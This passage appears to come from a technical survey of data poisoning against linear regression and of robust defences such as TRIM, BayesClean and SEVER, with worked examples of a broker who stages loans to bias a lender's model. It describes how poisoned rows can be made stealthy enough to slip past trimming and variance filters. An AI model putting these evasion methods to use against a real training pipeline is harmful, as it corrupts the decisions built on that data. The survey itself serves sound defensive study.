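The first theorem is that TRIM always stops. As with the earlier algorithm, no round can raise the loss on the kept rows, and there are only finitely many sets of n rows. In the experiments, TRIM stopped within a few dozen rounds.

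The second theorem limits the damage. Let ŵ be the best possible solution of the problem above, and let L be the training loss of the model fitted to the clean data alone, which for OLS is its MSE. Then there is a set D′ of (1 − γ)n clean rows for which

$$\text{MSE}(D',\hat w)\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,L.$$

The proof starts from the fact that keeping exactly the n clean rows is one of the options. The best solution therefore has a loss of at most L. At most γn of its n rows are poisoned, so at least (1 − γ)n are clean. The squared residuals of those clean rows add up to no more than the total for all n rows, and dividing by (1 − γ)n instead of n gives the factor.

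| γ | ε | Clean rows covered | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | 95% | 1.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.167 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 75% | 1.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 50% | 2 |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 20% | 5 |

Jagielski and colleagues summarise the theorem by saying that poisoning raises the MSE by a factor of at most 1.25. That bound is for γ = 0.20, but their experiments went up to a poisoned share of 20%, which corresponds to γ = 0.25 and a bound of 1.33.

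The theorem does not bound the error on the other γn clean rows. Jagielski and colleagues argue that when γ is small, the error on D′ must be close to the error on all clean rows, whichever rows D′ contains. This repeats the mistake in Liu and colleagues' proof, because D′ consists only of clean rows kept in the fit and can leave out every thatched house in the table.

The theorem also limits the error rather than the weights, so with noisy data the weights can be far from the true ones. In the broker's example, 100 staged loans among 10,000 clean ones give γ = 0.01. The clean MSE is 100, so the bound is 101.0. If the feature and the losses are normally distributed, leaving out the worst-fitting 1% of clean rows lowers the MSE by about 7.5%. Every slope between −1 and 5 then satisfies the bound, although the true slope is 2. The guarantee is much stronger when the clean rows lie close to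 their line. If they lie exactly on it, L is zero for OLS and the solution must fit every row in D′ perfectly.

### Finding the best set of rows

The second theorem describes the best possible solution, which TRIM may not find. *On the Least Trimmed Squares Estimator* (Mount, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2012) gives an exact algorithm for two or more features that takes roughly $n^{d+2}$ steps for n rows and d features, far fewer than trying every set of rows. With 584 rows, as in the house data at a 20% poisoned share, and only five features, that is still about 2 × 10¹⁹ steps. The paper also gives evidence that even approximate solutions need a lot of computation unless there are very few features. For a fixed number of features, a defender who accepts a slightly larger error and slightly fewer kept rows can use a fast method that solves the problem exactly on a random sample of the table.

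Statisticians usually use a heuristic called Fast-LTS. *A Fast Algorithm for S-Regression Estimates* describes how it creates many starting fits from small random samples, then improves each one by reselecting rows and refitting, as TRIM does. Mount and colleagues note that Fast-LTS works well in practice but does not guarantee the quality of the fit.

TRIM uses a single start with n rows, and can get stuck on a wrong slope as a result. In the earlier example, with 100 clean rows on a line of slope 1 and ten poisoned rows at (20, −20), nearly every such start leads to a slope of −0.956. If the defender instead starts from one randomly chosen row, that row is clean ten times out of eleven. When it is clean, TRIM finds the true slope at once.

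Small starts stop working when there are many features, because each start needs about as many rows as there are features, and all of those rows should be clean. When 20% of the rows are poisoned, a random sample of 20 rows is clean about 1.2% of the time, so a few hundred starts are enough. A sample of 275 rows is clean only about once in 4 × 10²⁶ tries.

### TRIM against older defences

Jagielski and colleagues compared TRIM with three older defences on the warfarin, loan and house data:

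- Huber regression penalises small residuals by their square but large ones only in proportion to their size.
- RANSAC fits a model to a random sample of rows and counts how many rows lie far from it. If there are too many, it discards the model and draws another sample.
- RONI, short for Reject On Negative Impact, comes from spam filtering. It trains the model with and without a given row, and removes the row if it makes predictions on a validation sample much worse.

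For ridge regression on house prices, the optimised attack had these effects:

| Defence | Test MSE relative to the unpoisoned model |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| Huber regression | 198 |
| RONI | 71.1 |
| RANSAC | 4.66 |
| TRIM | within 1% of 1 |

Huber regression's error was more than three times that of the undefended model, and RONI's was 18% higher than the undefended model's. TRIM's error was at most 1% above that of the unpoisoned model for ridge regression and LASSO on all three datasets, and for LASSO on house prices it was 6.4% lower. TRIM was also the fastest defence, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data, compared with 7.86 for Huber regression and 15.69 for RONI.

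Huber regression fails here because it limits the influence of a large residual but not the leverage of unusual features. Part of the gap may also come from a badly chosen penalty, which can do considerable harm by itself with 275 features and a few hundred rows. Jagielski and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by cross-validation, which tests each candidate value on held-out rows, but for Huber regression they report tuning only the threshold.

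Huber regression does much better when the attacker can change only the responses, as its resistance to the Flip attack showed. In *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator*, Dalalyan and Thompson proved that Huber regression with a LASSO penalty is nearly optimal in this setting if the features and noise are normally distributed. The error due to corruption is about σε, up to a logarithmic factor. Earlier proofs for the same estimator gave only $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is ten times as large at ε = 1%. Dalalyan and Thompson acknowledge that the constants in their theorem are too large for practical use.

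RANSAC has the same difficulty as Fast-LTS. Its samples ranged from 25 rows to the number of clean rows. Twenty-five rows are far too few for 275 features, and the largest samples almost always contain poison. RONI fails because it tests rows one at a time. A single staged loan changes the broker's slope by 0.003 and adds about 0.00001 to an MSE of 100, which is too small a change to detect with a validation sample of 50 rows.

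Two features of the test favoured TRIM. The researchers gave it the exact number of poisoned rows, although they also used this number to decide whether to accept a RANSAC model. They also designed the attack against a regression with no defence, so it could place rows far from the clean line without penalty. The results are therefore evidence that TRIM removes conspicuous poison extremely well, but not that it would work against an attacker who expects it.

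### Poison with ordinary residuals

Jagielski and colleagues accept that TRIM may keep some poisoned rows, but only ones that are close to the clean rows and "do not contribute much to poisoning the model". The broker's staged loans are a counterexample. Each one lies one standard deviation from the true line, and about a third of honest loans lie farther away. If losses are normally distributed and the defender drops 1% of the rows, which is the correct share, TRIM removes honest loans with residuals above about 2.6 standard deviations and keeps every staged loan.

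TRIM then leaves the slope slightly worse than no defence does. The honest loans with the largest residuals include many that would have pulled the line back towards its true position. The effect grows with the number of rows the defender drops, as the following figures show for a fixed intercept:

| Rows dropped | Cutoff, in standard deviations | Precision left, as a share of clean rows | Fitted slope (true value 2) |
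|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100% | 1.72 |
| 1% | 2.6 | 92% | 1.70 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 56% | 1.54 |
| 20% | 1.3 | 35% | 1.31 |

The third column shows how much precision the lender loses by trimming an unpoisoned table. Dropping the worst-fitting 20% of rows makes the slope as imprecise as if the lender had lost 65% of its data. Trimming also helps the broker, whose customers save about 2 percentage points if the lender drops 20% of the rows as a precaution, compared with 0.83 without a defence.

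When TRIM trims 40% of the rows, the residual cutoff falls to about 0.84 standard deviations, and the staged loans are finally removed. TRIM also removes 3,940 honest loans, and the fit to the remaining rows is only as precise as a fit to 13% of the clean rows.

### How many rows to drop

A defender rarely knows how many rows an attacker has added. Müller and colleagues added 4% poison to the warfarin, loan and house data and ran TRIM with assumed poison shares from 0 to 10%. Test error rose when the assumed share was too low, because some poison remained, and when it was too high, because TRIM discarded useful clean rows. They conclude that a defender cannot simply overestimate the share to be safe.

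Their own version, iTrim, runs TRIM repeatedly to search for the right share of rows to drop. It consistently outperformed the earlier defence in tests on 26 datasets. Such a search cannot just choose the share with the lowest training loss, because dropping more of the worst-fitting rows always lowers the loss. It needs some sign that the poison has gone, such as a loss that falls steeply at first and then levels off as more rows are dropped. Conspicuous poison produces this pattern, but the broker's loans do not, since they fit better than many honest ones.

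Even the correct number may not help if the poisoned rows have enough leverage. Take clean rows at x = 1 or x = −1 on a line of slope 1, and add γn poisoned rows at (a, −a). If the model first fits the whole table, the clean rows have larger residuals than the poisoned ones whenever

$$\gamma a>1.$$

TRIM drops clean rows instead of the ten rows at (20, −20) because those ten have γa = 2. At a = 4, a poisoning ratio above 0.25 is enough to cause this.

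### When exhaustive search picks the wrong features

More computing power would not remove these problems. Chen and colleagues proved that searching every set of n rows and every set of k features for the combination with the smallest error can choose the wrong features, even when the clean data are independent and normally distributed.

In their example, each of the k useful features has variance 1 and a weight of 1, and the noise has variance k. In the poisoned rows, the attacker sets the useful features to zero, gives one useless feature, the decoy, a huge value, and sets the response to the same value.

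A model with the right features cannot explain any of these rows. It has to drop all of them and keep every clean row, which gives an MSE of k. A model that replaces one useful feature with the decoy fits the poisoned rows perfectly. Its error variance on clean rows rises to k + 2, but it can leave out γn of them. If those are typical rows, the decoy wins when

$$(1-\gamma)(k+2)<k,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma>\frac{2}{k+2}.$$

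For ten useful features, this is 17%. Chen and colleagues allow for sampling error and get a threshold of about 3/(k + 1), or 27%. The real search is more fragile than either figure suggests, because it drops the worst-fitting clean rows rather than typical ones. With ten useful features and a large table, γ = 0.025 is enough.

This is consistent with TRIM's second theorem, whose proof also applies to a search restricted to k features. At k = 10 and γ = 0.025, the theorem allows an MSE of up to 10.26 on the clean rows that the search keeps, and the decoy model's MSE on them is within that bound, at 10.21. On all clean rows its MSE is 12, 20% above the true model's. The theorem limits the prediction error on part of the clean data, and a model with a wrong feature can meet that limit. The example also shows that the kept rows can be unrepresentative even when the data has no rare category.

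Chen and colleagues conclude that their method, the trimmed inner product, tolerates more corruption because its limit falls with √k log d instead of k. Ignoring constants, this is an advantage only if k exceeds (log d)², which is about 69 for 4,000 features.

### Trading damage for stealth

The broker's rows are inconspicuous because real loans constrain him. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues study attackers who choose to be inconspicuous, since a defender who notices poison may throw away the whole training set. They extend the usual attack with a second objective:

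$$\max_P\ a\cdot\text{MSE}(D',\hat w)-(1-a)\cdot R(P).$$

Here R is the risk of detection and the attacker picks a number a between 0 and 1. At a = 1 he cares only about damage, and at a = 0.1 mostly about stealth. Let r be a poisoned row's distance above or below the clean fit, and s the standard deviation of the clean residuals. Up to a constant, the risk is

$$R=\text{average of }(r-s)^2\;\times\;\text{average of }(r+s)^2.$$

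The risk is zero when the poisoned rows lie all exactly one standard deviation above the clean line or all exactly one below it. The broker's loans happen to meet this condition. A simpler measure, the average squared distance from the line, would have favoured rows on the line itself, which do no harm. The researchers had to rescale the two objectives. Without rescaling, the risk dominated, and the rows jumped from far outside the clean data to well inside them as soon as *a* fell below 1.

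The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, so the attack does not exploit the weaknesses of any particular defence. An attacker who knew the defence could probably do better.

### How much harm a stealthy row can do

The obvious counterargument is that a row close to the line has little effect. The arithmetic supports it for an undefended model. Suppose the attacker adds γn rows with feature value x, each at a distance r from the clean line, and the feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The slope then shifts by

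$$\frac{\gamma\,x\,r}{1+\gamma x^2}.$$

The shift grows with $x$ only up to a point, because a line that already passes close to the poisoned rows cannot move much further towards them. It is largest at $x=1/\sqrt\gamma$, where it equals $r\sqrt\gamma/2$. The MSE on the clean rows rises by the square of the shift, which is at most $\gamma r^2/4$. The same limit holds for OLS with any number of features, correlated or not, because an attacker who wants to distort several directions has to divide the poisoned rows among them.

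As a share of the clean MSE, the largest possible increase is:

| ε | γ | Rows 1 standard deviation away | 2 away | 3 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.3% | 5.3% | 12% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 6.3% | 25% | 56% |
| 45% | 0.82 | 20% | 82% | 184% |

An attacker who reduces his rows' residuals from three standard deviations to one needs at least nine times as many rows to raise the error by the same amount. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues acknowledge that stealth makes each row less harmful. They argue that such attacks are still a serious threat because hijacked sensors can supply rows easily, but this argument is weaker where each row requires a real borrower or a recorded house sale.

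The overall MSE is the wrong measure when an attacker wants a particular error. The broker raises the MSE by less than 0.1% and still earns about $82,600 a year. At γ = 0.25, the most damaging feature value is only two standard deviations from the mean, so a filter for unusual features would probably miss these rows too.

### Defences that made predictions worse

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested the attack on loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and household energy use. Poisoned rows replaced up to 45% of the training data. The defences were TRIM, Huber regression and SEVER, a method from 2019 that removes rows with an unusual effect on the fit.

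Against the stealthiest attacks (a = 0.1), most defences gave worse predictions than no defence. Even when the attacker ignored stealth, some defences helped only while the poisoned share was below about 15%. Huber regression did badly on every dataset except energy use. Attacks on small neural networks produced the same pattern.

They also ran TRIM on artificial data with one feature and gave it the exact number of poisoned rows. It still failed once poisoned rows made up more than about 24% of the table. They believe the fit had moved so far towards the poison that the clean rows had errors as large as those of the poisoned rows, as the condition on γa describes in the simpler example.

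The losses on the real datasets are less clear evidence against trimming. For defences that need a preset number of rows to reject, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set that number at 40% of the table, regardless of how much was poisoned. When 5% was poisoned, TRIM had to discard clean rows amounting to at least 35% of the table. At that share, poisoned rows one standard deviation away can raise an undefended model's error by only 1.3%, so trimming could reduce the error only slightly but could raise it a lot by discarding clean rows. A defender who doesn't know the poisoned share faces this problem in practice, but could choose a figure well below 40%.

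### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which does not need the number of poisoned rows. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives every prediction a standard deviation as well as a mean. The variance of a prediction has two parts:

$$s^2(x)=\text{noise variance}+x^\top V x,$$

where V measures the uncertainty about the weights. BayesClean keeps rows whose response lies within $c_1$ standard deviations of the prediction, flags those between $c_1$ and $c_2$ for inspection, and rejects the rest. The experiments on real data used $c_1$ = 0.5 and $c_2$ = 1.5 throughout, and the researchers rejected the flagged rows too.

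In the artificial example, BayesClean still filtered out the poison when the poisoned share was 30%, where TRIM failed. On the four real datasets, it helped more consistently than TRIM, SEVER and Proda, a defence by Wen and colleagues that fits models to many small random groups of rows. BayesClean was competitive against small, aggressive attacks, and did better than most of the other defences once the poisoned share passed 20 to 30%, including against stealthy attacks.

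BayesClean still has a strict cutoff, keeping only rows within half a standard deviation of their predictions. If the noise is normally distributed, only 38% of clean rows fall in that range, so the method rejects 62% of an unpoisoned table, more than the 40% its rivals had to reject. On the Boston data, about 97 of 253 rows would remain to estimate 13 weights.

The rule as printed also has a problem. It compares the absolute values of the response and the upper limit. Suppose the prediction is −10 with a standard deviation of 2. The upper limit is −9, so the rule rejects a response of −10, which matches the prediction exactly, and accepts one of +9. If the experiments used this version, they did not test the interval the text describes.

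BayesClean also assumes that the noise is normal and has the same spread in every row. If valuation errors are larger for expensive houses, it will reject too many of those houses. It depends on large residuals almost as much as TRIM does. When rows far outnumber features, uncertainty about the weights adds little to the variance, so the rule is nearly a fixed limit on residuals. The limit is widest for rows with unusual features, so an attacker can get larger residuals past it in the rows that have the most leverage.

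BayesClean with a symmetric interval removes all 100 staged rows from the broker's loans, but the slope recovers only from 1.72 to 1.75. It measures residuals from a line that the broker has already tilted, so it keeps only the honest loans close to that line. TRIM refits and reselects until the result stops changing, whereas BayesClean does so only once.

If the staged loans each end in a 5% loss instead of full repayment, they lie half a standard deviation from the true line. BayesClean then keeps them all, and the slope falls to about 1.58, compared with 1.86 without any defence.

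## Weaker assumptions in later methods and what they cost

TRIM and BayesClean assess each row by its own residual, so they keep poisoned rows that fit as well as clean ones. Many later methods instead try to detect the effect of a group of poisoned rows on the whole table. Most of their error bounds also cover the clean rows that a method drops, unlike the theorem behind TRIM. These bounds need an assumption about the clean data, and weakening it usually lowers accuracy or requires more rows or computing time.

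In this section, "error" means the typical gap between the fitted model's predictions and the true model's. The formulas leave out constants and most logarithms, so numbers calculated from them only indicate scale.

### Attackers who change only responses

*Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* introduced TORRENT, which predates TRIM and works in nearly the same way. TORRENT starts from a fit to the whole table and keeps (1 − β)n rows in each round, where β is an upper limit on ε. Its theorem covers the algorithm as run, while TRIM's bound covers only the best possible solution.

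The theorem needs the information about every weight to be spread over many rows. Take any direction in the space of features and add up the squared values of a set of rows along it. Let Λ be the largest such sum for any βn rows in any direction, and λ the smallest for any (1 − β)n rows. If

$$(1+\sqrt2)\,\Lambda<\lambda$$

and the clean rows lie exactly on the model, TORRENT converges quickly to the true weights. Correlated features do no harm, because the condition only has to hold after some rescaling of the features.

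With normally distributed features, the condition holds with high probability if β is below 1/65, or about 1.5%, and the number of rows is at least a constant times the number of features. The limit is this low partly because of the proof, since the condition itself holds up to a β of about 5% for a single normal feature and a large table. In simulations, TORRENT still worked with around 40% of responses corrupted, but those errors were placed at random. Larger errors made the problem easier because they were easier to detect.

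The condition fails when a category is rare. Removing the 14 thatched houses of the earlier example leaves 1,386 rows with no variation in the thatch column, so λ is zero once β reaches 1%. An attacker who changes the prices of eight of the 14 houses can make most of the thatched houses show a false premium. The condition also fails when a feature has a heavy tail. Among the 10,000 customers with a Pareto feature, the 54 with the largest values supplied more than half of the variance, so the condition fails at a β of 0.54%.

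Methods can assume less about the features if the attacker must choose the errors without seeing the data. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (2019) extends thresholding to noise as heavy-tailed as the Cauchy distribution, which has no finite mean. Norman and colleagues point out that all earlier work on this kind of attacker assumed some variance in every direction of the feature space. A complete set of one-hot columns violates that assumption.

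Their own algorithm drops it. It goes through the rows once, adjusts the weights slightly after each row to reduce the Huber loss, and finally averages the weights from all steps. Suppose that the features are centred on zero, no row is longer than 1, the true weights have length at most D, and the noise never exceeds s. Then

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{prediction error})^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{(6D+s)\,D}{(1-\varepsilon)\sqrt n}.$$

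The error goes to zero at any ε below 1, and the analyst does not need to know ε. If every direction has some variance, the squared error falls roughly as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, and the features do not need to be centred.

If the features are centred, the average loss on the corrupted rows is no lower at false weights than at the true ones. Moving the weights away from the truth changes each corrupted row's residual by an amount that depends only on its features. With centred features, this amount averages zero whatever error the attacker added, and because the Huber loss is convex, such a change cannot reduce the average loss. With uncentred features, the change can have a non-zero average and cancel the attacker's errors. In a complete set of one-hot columns, the attacker can therefore distort the general level of prices but not the differences between categories.

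### Why poison leaves a trace in the variance

An attacker who writes whole rows can give them small residuals, but he cannot hide their combined effect as easily. Here, a row's pull means its feature value times its residual. Up to a constant, this is the negative gradient of the row's squared error. The equation that replaced training in the analysis of attacks requires all the pulls to add up to zero at the OLS fit.

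Suppose the feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and poison has shifted the slope by δ. The clean rows then pull the slope back towards its true value with an average force of δ. The poisoned rows must balance them, and since they make up only a share ε of the table, their average pull must be

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\delta$$

in the opposite direction. The fewer they are, the harder each has to pull. These two averages alone give the pulls a variance of

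$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2+\varepsilon\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\delta\right)^2=\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\delta^2.$$

At ε = 1% this is 99δ². The attacker can reduce it only by accepting a smaller shift or supplying more rows. Varying his rows would only add to the variance.

The earlier examples with 100 clean rows at x = 1 or x = −1 show how this helps:

| Poisoned rows | Fitted slope (true value 1) | Size of residual, clean and poisoned | Size of pull, clean and poisoned |
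|---|---|---|---|
| One at (10, −10) | 0 | 1 and 10 | 1 and 100 |
| Ten at (10, −10) | −0.82 | 1.8 and 1.8 | 1.8 and 18 |
| Ten at (20, −20) | −0.95 | 1.95 and 0.98 | 1.95 and 19.5 |

Checking residuals fails to identify the ten poisoned rows at (10, −10) and wrongly flags the clean rows when the poison is at (20, −20), but checking the pulls identifies the poison every time.

With several features, a row's pull has one number per feature, and the poisoned pulls must line up along the direction in which the weights have moved, so direction is far more informative than size. With 275 uncorrelated features, ε = 5% and a shift of half a σ, the poisoned rows must have an average pull of 9.5σ along one direction. A typical clean pull has a length of about 18σ, spread over all 275 features, so a filter for long pulls would remove clean rows first. Along the attacker's direction, however, clean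 pulls have a standard deviation of only about 1.2σ.

To call a variance unusual, the analyst needs to know how large it would be without poison. A clean row with feature value x and noise z has pull x(z + δx). If noise and features are independent, the variance of this pull is σ² plus a multiple of δ² that depends on the fourth moment of the features. For normal features it is σ² + 2δ². A bound on the fourth moment therefore limits how large the clean variance can be. An analyst who knows the clean variance only to within a constant factor will notice the poison once δ²/ε clearly exceeds σ², so the attacker can shift the slope by about $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. If the features have a tail index below 4, clean pulls can have infinite variance, and one very rich customer may have more pull than all the attacker's rows.

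Better knowledge of the clean variance lowers the limit. An analyst who knows the variance to within a fraction of about ε can detect an excess of εσ², so the attacker can shift the slope by only about σε. This is the smallest error that any method can guarantee against an attacker who writes whole rows.

The broker stays below these limits. His 100 staged loans shift the slope by 0.28 and raise the variance from 100 to about 107.6. At ε = 1% and σ = 10, a guarantee of $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ allows a shift of 1, more than three times the shift he needs.

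### Normal features, with and without known covariances

*Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart, 2018) applies this principle to normally distributed features. If the analyst knows the covariances, he can rescale the features to make them isotropic. The average product of features and response then equals the weights, as in the trimmed inner product. The method finds the direction in which these products vary most, rather than trimming each feature separately. If the variance in that direction is too large, it finds a threshold beyond which there are more extreme values than clean data would produce, and drops the rows past it.

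At first the error grows with the size of the true weights, a weakness the trimmed inner product shares. The method removes this dependence by subtracting the current predictions from the responses and working on what is left. The final error is

$$\sigma\,\varepsilon\ln(1/\varepsilon),$$

or 0.046σ at ε = 1%, with about d/ε² rows. OLS needs as many rows on clean data to bring its sampling error down to σε. For the broker's lender, this bound still allows a slope error of 0.46.

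If the analyst does not know the covariances, he can estimate them robustly first, which takes about d²/ε² rows. These rows need no responses, so a lender could include loans that are still running. An exhaustive search would need only d/ε² rows, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of features.

Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart also give evidence that efficient algorithms need the extra rows. Their lower bound applies to statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through queries for approximate averages of functions of a row. Filters based on variances belong to this class, as did every recent algorithm for robust estimation with many features when the paper appeared. With far fewer than d² rows, such an algorithm cannot guarantee an error below about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ unless it makes exponentially many queries.

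The proof constructs an attack that does not show up in the variance of the whole table. The clean features vary slightly less in the direction of the true weights than in other directions, and the poisoned rows vary just enough more in that direction to make the table look isotropic. The poisoned rows also make the averages and third moments at every value of the response match those of isotropic normal data. Only fourth moments could reveal the attack, and an analyst needs about d² rows to estimate these accurately in all directions at once. Someone who knew the clean covariances would see the excess variance immediately.

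An algorithm of another kind might beat this bound, and the argument for it applies only when ε is at least about 1/ln d, which is 18% for 275 features. For smaller shares, *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) shows how to estimate the covariances to within a fixed percentage from roughly d + ε²d² rows. With 275 features and ε = 1%, the second term is only about 8. The paper also gives evidence that the ε²d² term is necessary for algorithms based on low-degree polynomials.

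Adil and colleagues avoid estimating the covariances. Their algorithm alternates between fitting the model and filtering rows. As mentioned earlier, its error is about $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon\kappa}$, where κ is the largest variance in any direction divided by the smallest. An earlier analysis of the algorithm required about d² rows. Adil and colleagues reduced this to about d/ε⁴ for normal features, with a running time of about $nd\sqrt\kappa/\varepsilon$.

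| Features | ε | Known covariances, d/ε² | Estimated covariances, d²/ε² | No covariance estimate, d/ε⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 2,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |
| 20 | 1% | 200,000 | 4 million | 2 billion |
| 275 | 10% | 27,500 | 7.6 million | 2.8 million |
| 275 | 1% | 2.8 million | 756 million | 28 billion |

Avoiding the covariance estimate reduces the number of rows needed only if d exceeds 1/ε², which is 100 features at ε = 10% and 10,000 at ε = 1%. The lender with 20 features and 10,000 customers has far more than d² rows, but fewer than d²/ε² even at ε = 10%.

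Adil and colleagues also explain why their guarantee fails when εκ is large. Suppose the clean features have a variance of 1 in most directions but only 1/κ in the direction of the true weights. The attacker adds rows with a large variance in that direction and with the opposite relation to the response. If εκ is at least 1 − ε, he can make the table look isotropic and remove all correlation between features and response. Beyond that limit, there is evidence that an efficient algorithm needs about

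$$\min\big(d\,\varepsilon^2\kappa^2,\;\varepsilon^2d^2\big)$$

rows to do much better than setting every weight to zero. Nobody has found an algorithm that succeeds with so few rows when κ is below $\sqrt d$.

### Moments with an algebraic certificate

Klivans, Kothari and Meka (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression*, replaced normality with a condition on moments. Let z be the gap between the fitted and the true prediction for a clean row. They require a constant C such that, for every choice of fitted weights,

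$$\text{average of } z^4\;\le\;C^2\,\big(\text{average of } z^2\big)^2.$$

Features with this property are hypercontractive. For normal features C² is 3.

The condition closes the gap in the proofs for trimmed regression, which leave out the clean rows that the defender drops. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dropped share ε of the clean rows can account for at most a fraction

$$C\sqrt\varepsilon$$

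of the total squared gap. With normal features and ε = 1%, this is 17%. At least 83% of the squared gap therefore lies in the rows the model keeps, and a model that predicts well there must predict well overall.

C can be large when a category is rare. The thatch column is 1 for 1% of houses and 0 for the rest, so its second and fourth moments are both 0.01, and C must be at least 10. With C = 10 and ε = 1%, the fraction $C\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 1, so all of the error can be in the dropped rows, as in the attack on the thatch premium. The theorem requires ε to be below a constant times 1/C². In a table with one-hot columns, the poisoned share must therefore be below a constant times the share of the rarest category.

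This argument justifies an exhaustive search for the best-fitting rows, which is too slow to run. Klivans and colleagues use the sum-of-squares technique to replace the search with a convex problem. Its solution need not correspond to a real choice of rows and weights, but it satisfies any inequality that follows from the constraints by a short algebraic proof built from squares of polynomials. The moment condition must therefore have such a proof, and distributions for which it does are called "certifiably" hypercontractive.

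Many distributions have this certificate, including normal distributions and products of distributions with a limited range. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) proves that every sub-Gaussian distribution has one. Heavy-tailed features can also have one if they are combinations of independent factors with bounded moments.

With four moments, the excess squared error is about $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\sigma^2$, which corresponds to a prediction error of σε^{1/4}, or 0.32σ at ε = 1%. Bakshi and Prasad (2020), in *Robust Linear Regression*, improved this considerably. If m moments have certificates, their error is

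$$\sigma\varepsilon^{1-1/m}\ \text{ for independent noise,}\qquad \sigma\varepsilon^{1-2/m}\ \text{ for noise that depends on the features.}$$

At ε = 1% and m = 4, these rates are 0.03σ and 0.10σ. Bakshi and Prasad proved that no method can achieve better rates under the same conditions. A valuation company whose errors grow with the price of the house would normally have to accept the larger figure. The smaller one applies only if large errors do not coincide too often with extreme features, a condition they state in terms of moments.

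They also proved that finite variance alone is not enough, even without noise. For example, suppose 99% of clean rows have x = 0 and the rest have x = 10 or x = −10. The variance of x is 1, but all the information about the slope is in 1% of the rows, and an attacker who can replace 1% of the table can replace all of those rows.

The drawback is heavy computation. The method needs about (d ln d)^{O(m)} rows and takes n^{O(m)} steps, where O(m) stands for an unspecified multiple of m. If that multiple were 1, 20 features and four moments would require 13 million rows and about 10²⁸ steps.

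Anderson, Bakshi and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Optimal Private Regression in Polynomial Time*, reduced these drawbacks for normal features with unknown covariances. Their sum-of-squares method achieves an error of σε ln(1/ε) with about d²/ε² rows, regardless of κ. This matches the 2018 method, but the new method is also differentially private, meaning that changing one row can barely change the probability of any output. Privacy and protection against poisoning are related because both limit the influence of individual rows. Privacy requires few extra rows. With 20 features, a target error of 0.1σ and a privacy parameter of 1, robustness requires about 40,000 rows and privacy a few hundred more.

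### SEVER

SEVER applies the variance test without certificates or normal features. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, describe it as an addition to whatever training method the analyst already uses:

1. Fit the model as usual.
2. Compute every row's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each row by its squared value along that direction.
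4. If the scores add up to more than a set limit, draw a random cutoff between zero and the largest score, delete the rows above it, and start again.

A row's chance of deletion is proportional to its score. As long as the poisoned rows account for more than half of the total score, each round deletes more poisoned rows than clean ones on average. With ten poisoned rows at (20, −20), they account for 91% of the total.

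For linear regression, SEVER's error is about $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the features have bounded fourth moments and the noise is independent of them. Each round takes little more computation than an ordinary fit, but the proof requires about d⁵/ε² rows, or 320 million for d = 20 features at ε = 10%.

The experiments used far fewer. One dataset recorded how strongly drug candidates affect a protein, with 3,084 training rows and 410 features. The researchers designed poisoned rows that make ridge regression set every weight to zero. With y⊤X for the clean products of responses and features, and p poisoned rows, each poisoned row is

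$$x=\frac{1}{a\,p}\,y^\top X,\qquad y=-b,$$

where a and b are constants. For the 100 clean rows of the first example, with one poisoned row and both constants at 10, this formula gives exactly (10, −10). The researchers then tuned the constants so that the older defences would miss the rows.

At γ = 0.10, SEVER's test MSE was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 without poison. Most of the others did worse than removing nothing. SEVER's error also stayed fairly low when the researchers tuned the attack against it. But its margin over the best alternative was small, every filter was given the amount of poison, and the researchers chose the ridge penalty using clean data.

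In a test on spam classification with 1% poison, SEVER misclassified at most 7.34% of emails, against 13.43 to 20.48% for the other defences and 3% without poison. With 3% poison, its error reached 13.53%. Some poisoned emails had a gradient of zero because the model classified them correctly, so SEVER could detect them only after removing the others. A third round of filtering brought the error down to at most 7.4%.

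Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often have large variance in a few directions and small variance in many. A single variance limit then fits poorly, because clean gradients may exceed it in some directions while poison stays below it in others.

SEVER would not stop the broker either. Each staged loan has a pull of 27.5. If the feature and the losses are normally distributed, about 2.6% of honest loans have a larger pull, so a filter that drops the 1% of rows with the highest scores would remove only honest loans.

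### Few useful features among many

In sparse regression, only k of the d features are useful. In 2018, Liu and colleagues gave the first efficient method for this problem whose tolerance for corrupted rows does not shrink as k grows. *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* (Liu and Novikov, 2024) extended such guarantees to correlated features with heavy tails.

Their method cuts off extreme feature values, filters the features, and then fits a Huber regression with a LASSO penalty. Cutting off values could distort the relation between features and response, so they set the cutoff so high that it affects the useful features in at most a share ε of the rows, and they count those rows as additional poison. The noise can be almost anything that does not depend on the features, as long as at least 1% of the rows have an error of at most σ. In the bounds for this method, σ stands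 for that limit instead of a standard deviation.

| Error | Rows | For k = 10, d = 4,000, ε = 10% | For k = 10, d = 4,000, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ | k² ln d/ε | 8,300 | 83,000 |
| σε^{3/4} | k⁴ ln d/ε³ | 83 million | 83 billion |

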